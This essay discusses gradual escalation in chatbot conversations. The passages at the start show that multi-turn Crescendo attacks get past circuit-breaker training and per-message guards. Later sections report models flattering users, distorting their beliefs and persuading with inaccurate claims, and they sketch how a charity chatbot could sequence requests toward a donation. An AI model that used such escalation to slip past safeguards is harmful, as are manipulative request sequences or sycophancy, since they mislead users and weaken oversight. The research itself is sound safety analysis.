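A safeguard that checks each message separately can miss an attack in which every message looks ordinary. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against it 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the unprotected model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks. The two studies used different attacks and judges, but the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%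 is large enough to suggest that the protection carries over poorly to conversations.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in guards, the separate programs that screen a chatbot's conversations. Early guards judged each message or reply on its own, but some newer ones respond to gradual escalation by reading the conversation so far and tracking how risk builds up. Even this may not be enough, because a user can spread a harmful task over separate conversations that each look harmless, as Li and colleagues point out. To catch this, a company would have to link a user's conversations, which would reduce the user's privacy.

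A guard also has to be able to interpret the messages it checks. Gibbs and colleagues tested two guards on their coded requests split across messages. When the guards ran on GPT-3.5, both missed more attacks if they checked the whole conversation instead of each message separately. The miss rate rose from 45.5% to 62.2% for one guard and from 5.2% to 17.5% for the other. With the more capable GPT-4, neither guard missed any.

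One of the GPT-4 guards flagged 96.1% of completely harmless coded conversations, and a guard that flags nearly everything will catch attacks whether or not it can recognize them. The other flagged only 2.1%, but this rose to 35.7% when harmless requests contained alarming words, as in a question about preventing domestic abuse. Ordinary users don't write in code, so these error rates don't apply directly to them. But they do ask innocent questions about alarming subjects, and a student whose questions move from the causes of a war to its weapons may look much like an attacker.

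When attacks are rare, even a guard with a low error rate can interrupt many more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack, and a guard catches every attack but wrongly flags 2.1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would stop 100 attacks and interrupt about 2,100 harmless conversations, or 21 for every attack. Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes computing power. Over 20 exchanges of equal length, a guard that did this would process about ten times as much text as one that read each exchange once, unless it could reuse its earlier work.

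Gong and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't block anyone. Automated attackers often use a second model to score each reply and decide what to ask next. The defence keeps the meaning of the chatbot's replies but rewords them to distort these scores. Rewording only the first reply lowered the success of one attack. The defence would do little against a person who judges the replies without a scoring model, and ordinary users would get reworded answers too. It also wouldn't address safeguards that weaken in long conversations where nobody is attacking, whereas a guard that reads the whole conversation might.

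## Chatbots that lead people step by step

The research on people applies directly when a chatbot makes the requests, because a person is the one being led. A chatbot usually makes both requests itself, without a pause. In the experiments on people, this worked badly when the second request was for something different and well when it was for more of the same task, as in the continued-questions procedure. How a chatbot divides up its overall request may therefore matter more than how small the first part is.

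### One charity, two second requests

Suppose a charity that cleans up rivers has a chatbot on its website. A visitor asks about a receipt for last year's gift. The chatbot answers, then asks her to sign a petition against dumping sewage. As soon as she signs, the chatbot asks for a monthly donation. Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, used the same sequence of a petition followed by a donation request on a humanitarian organisation's site, but with web pages instead of a chatbot.

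Signing and donating are different tasks, even for the same cause. The chatbot is in the same position as the person in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment who asked for more immediately after a first request. If 1,000 visitors responded as those participants did, 70 would agree to donate, compared with 270 if the chatbot had asked for the donation without making a smaller request first.

Suppose the chatbot instead asks three questions about the rivers she visits, and then asks whether she would answer twenty more. At the rates in Burger's review, 533 of 1,000 visitors would agree, compared with 279 of 1,000 who heard only the longer request. Real visitors would agree at different rates, but the example shows how a small first request could raise or lower the number who agree to the same chatbot's larger one.

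A designer could try to make the donation seem like the next step in the conversation. After the three questions, the chatbot might ask which river most needs help, then what a fair monthly contribution would be, and then show a form with that amount filled in. Each step resembles the one before, although the last one costs money. The visitor may treat all this as one task, or she may notice the change when she sees the form. Experiments with only two requests can't show which is more likely.

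In Chartrand and colleagues' experiment, either a delay or a new requester removed people's resistance. A chatbot can wait two days before making the next request if the service stores past conversations and can send messages. It can also pass the visitor to an assistant with another name, but people might not accept a renamed program as somebody new.

### What happened when machines asked

Researchers tested the technique online before today's chatbots existed. In 2002 Nicolas Guéguen found that students were more willing to complete a questionnaire for a stranger who had first e-mailed them for help with a computer file.

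*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) is the closest test of the technique with a chatbot. It used the continued-questions procedure, with the chatbot making the requests. Participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. Some then rated the conversation from one to five stars, and the chatbot immediately asked them to fill in a questionnaire on the same subject, which would take five to seven minutes. The chatbot asked the control group only to fill in the questionnaire.

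The experiment also varied how human the chatbot seemed. One version called itself Alex, wrote "I" and made small talk, while the other did none of this.

| Chatbot | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike | 84% | 95% |

Adam and colleagues misread an odds ratio of 2.5 when they write that people who had given a rating were more than twice as likely to agree. With the plain chatbot, 77% of those people agreed, compared with 63% of the control group. That is a rate ratio of 1.22, well below the 1.91 that Burger found for people. But because 63% of the control group agreed, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.59.

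A more serious problem is that the analysis leaves out 22 people who refused to give a star rating, which is the mistake described earlier with the soap survey. If the 153 people in the analysis were split about evenly, 76 gave a rating and 77 heard only the larger request. About 65 of the 76 would then have agreed to the questionnaire. If the 22 refusers were included and none of them would have agreed, the rate would fall from 86% to 66%, compared with about 74% in the control group, which would mean that the technique lowered agreement. The two groups would have agreed at about the same rate if about seven of the 22 had agreed.

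The experiment doesn't establish that the first request helped. The evidence for the humanlike version's advantage is stronger, because it doesn't depend on excluding people from one group. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, since the conversation ended after they answered and nobody had to fill in the questionnaire.

*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) describes a related experiment in Second Life, an online world where people appear as characters called avatars. An experimenter's avatar asked other users to teleport with it to a virtual Rio and pose for a screenshot. In half the cases, it first asked for a screenshot where they already were. When the avatar looked human, 32.5% of users agreed to the trip without the first request and 71.2% after it. When the avatar was a flower, a balloon or a cube, the figures were 35.8% and 39.1%.

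A person controlled the avatar in every case, so the difference came from its appearance. This might mean that people feel little need to be consistent towards something that looks like an object. The bank experiment supports that idea less, because the rise after a star rating did not depend significantly on how strongly people felt a human presence in the chat. However, 153 participants could easily have been too few to detect such a difference.

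The Second Life analysis also leaves out the 87 of 287 people who refused the first request. If none of them would have gone to Rio, there was almost no difference in agreement across all avatars: 104 of 287 people (36.2%) agreed after a first request and 69 of 200 (34.5%) agreed without one. The omission matters less to the result for humanlike avatars. If refusals were also spread evenly across the avatars, about 50% of the people approached by humanlike avatars would have agreed, still well above 32.5%.

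Other experiments have tested asking for personal information in small steps. In *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2026) varied the sign-up form of an international money transfer company. The form, shown to 2,504 users, had fields for their country, name, phone number and e-mail address. According to Ben-Gurion University, putting the least intrusive items first raised sign-ups by 35%, and spreading the items over several pages raised sign-ups by 55%.

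In *Disclosure decisions* (2026), Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues asked 1,276 people 18 questions, including some about drug use and sexual preferences. People disclosed most when the invasive questions came late. This matches what Hornik and Zaig found by telephone in 1991. Themistocleous and colleagues used questionnaires, but they suggest that the finding extends to chatbots.

These results matter commercially, but they come from changes in the order or layout of the same questions. A form spread over several pages also hides how much it will ask for, so people who would have left if they had seen everything at once may start it. Commitment could add to that effect, but it isn't needed to explain the rise. *Tell me more, tell me more* comes closer to testing the effect of an earlier disclosure. In its laboratory study, people were asked for real personal data and revealed more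 at a later request. A second study, run online, replicated the increase.

Much less is known about today's language models as requesters. Siddique and Kwon (2025) describe how AI sales agents might use foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques, but they offer predictions for others to test.

### Persuasion that doesn't depend on small steps

There is much stronger evidence that conversations with language models change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

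In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

Neither study compares a target request with and without an earlier small agreement. Both show that conversation persuades, but the effect could have other causes. In a conversation, a model can answer objections, supply more facts and hold a person's attention for longer than it can with a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded most when they filled their replies with factual claims, many of them inaccurate in the most persuasive versions. This suggests that information, or what looked like information, was an important cause.

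To isolate the effect of the small steps, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments over the same number of messages and ask only one group for a minor concession along the way.

### Patience, personalisation and scale

Even a weak technique could matter when a chatbot uses it, because a chatbot can hold many conversations at once and, unlike a human fundraiser, doesn't get tired or forget people. Burger's average effect was r = .05 when the same person made a different request immediately after the first. When about half of people agree, that means a difference of about five percentage points, which would be 50,000 extra agreements among a million people asked. A company can also try thousands of wordings and keep those that work, whereas most psychologists tested a single script.

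But half of the studies behind that .05 found a negative effect, so a company that used the technique carelessly could lose agreements on the same scale. The company could also test direct requests as thoroughly as sequences, and might find a direct request that works better than any sequence.

Personalisation might help a chatbot choose steps that suit each person. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel point out in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) that a chatbot can learn about someone during the conversation, and they cite studies in which messages fitted to personality or political ideology were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, less than one percentage point on average. Neither result is about choosing a first request. Guadagno and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door technique can put off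 people who don't value consistency, so a chatbot that knew who valued consistency could in principle use it only on them.

A chatbot's ability to wait between requests is the advantage with the best experimental support, since a two-day wait helped considerably in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment. But a chatbot that keeps asking within one conversation gives resistance no time to fade, and users can close a window more easily than they can shut the door on a neighbour.

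### Drift that nobody planned

Some of the most serious concerns are about gradual escalation without a target request. A person might talk to a chatbot for weeks about a theory, a grievance or a relationship and end up with beliefs or habits that neither the person nor the company intended. Small steps may still matter in these cases. If a user wonders whether a coincidence means something and the model calls the idea intriguing, the user may return with a bolder version. The model's next reply is then based on a conversation that already treats the idea as worth considering.

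In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in a statement called *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. People who use Crescendo exploit a similar weakness on purpose, but here the user may be in distress and not trying to get round the safeguards.

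A model's tendency to agree could make the drift worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users may also reward replies that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions.

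Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They included replies that confirmed users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them, and personal messages that the model wrote in full and users seemed to send unchanged. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

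Data of this kind can show that such conversations happen, roughly how often, and on what subjects, but not what the user would have believed without the chatbot. Someone who already feels persecuted may seek out long conversations about it, so the belief could cause the conversation instead of the other way round. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't observe users outside the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm as it appeared in the text.

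An experiment can separate cause from effect only if it randomises the suspected cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use, heavy use to loneliness, or both.

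Companies could run experiments on long conversations without encouraging anyone to talk for longer. In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. If a company showed such reminders to a randomly chosen half of its users, any later difference in dependence between the two halves would be evidence that the reminders caused it. Random assignment could also test whether starting a fresh context after a long conversation stops a model from building on its own earlier agreement.
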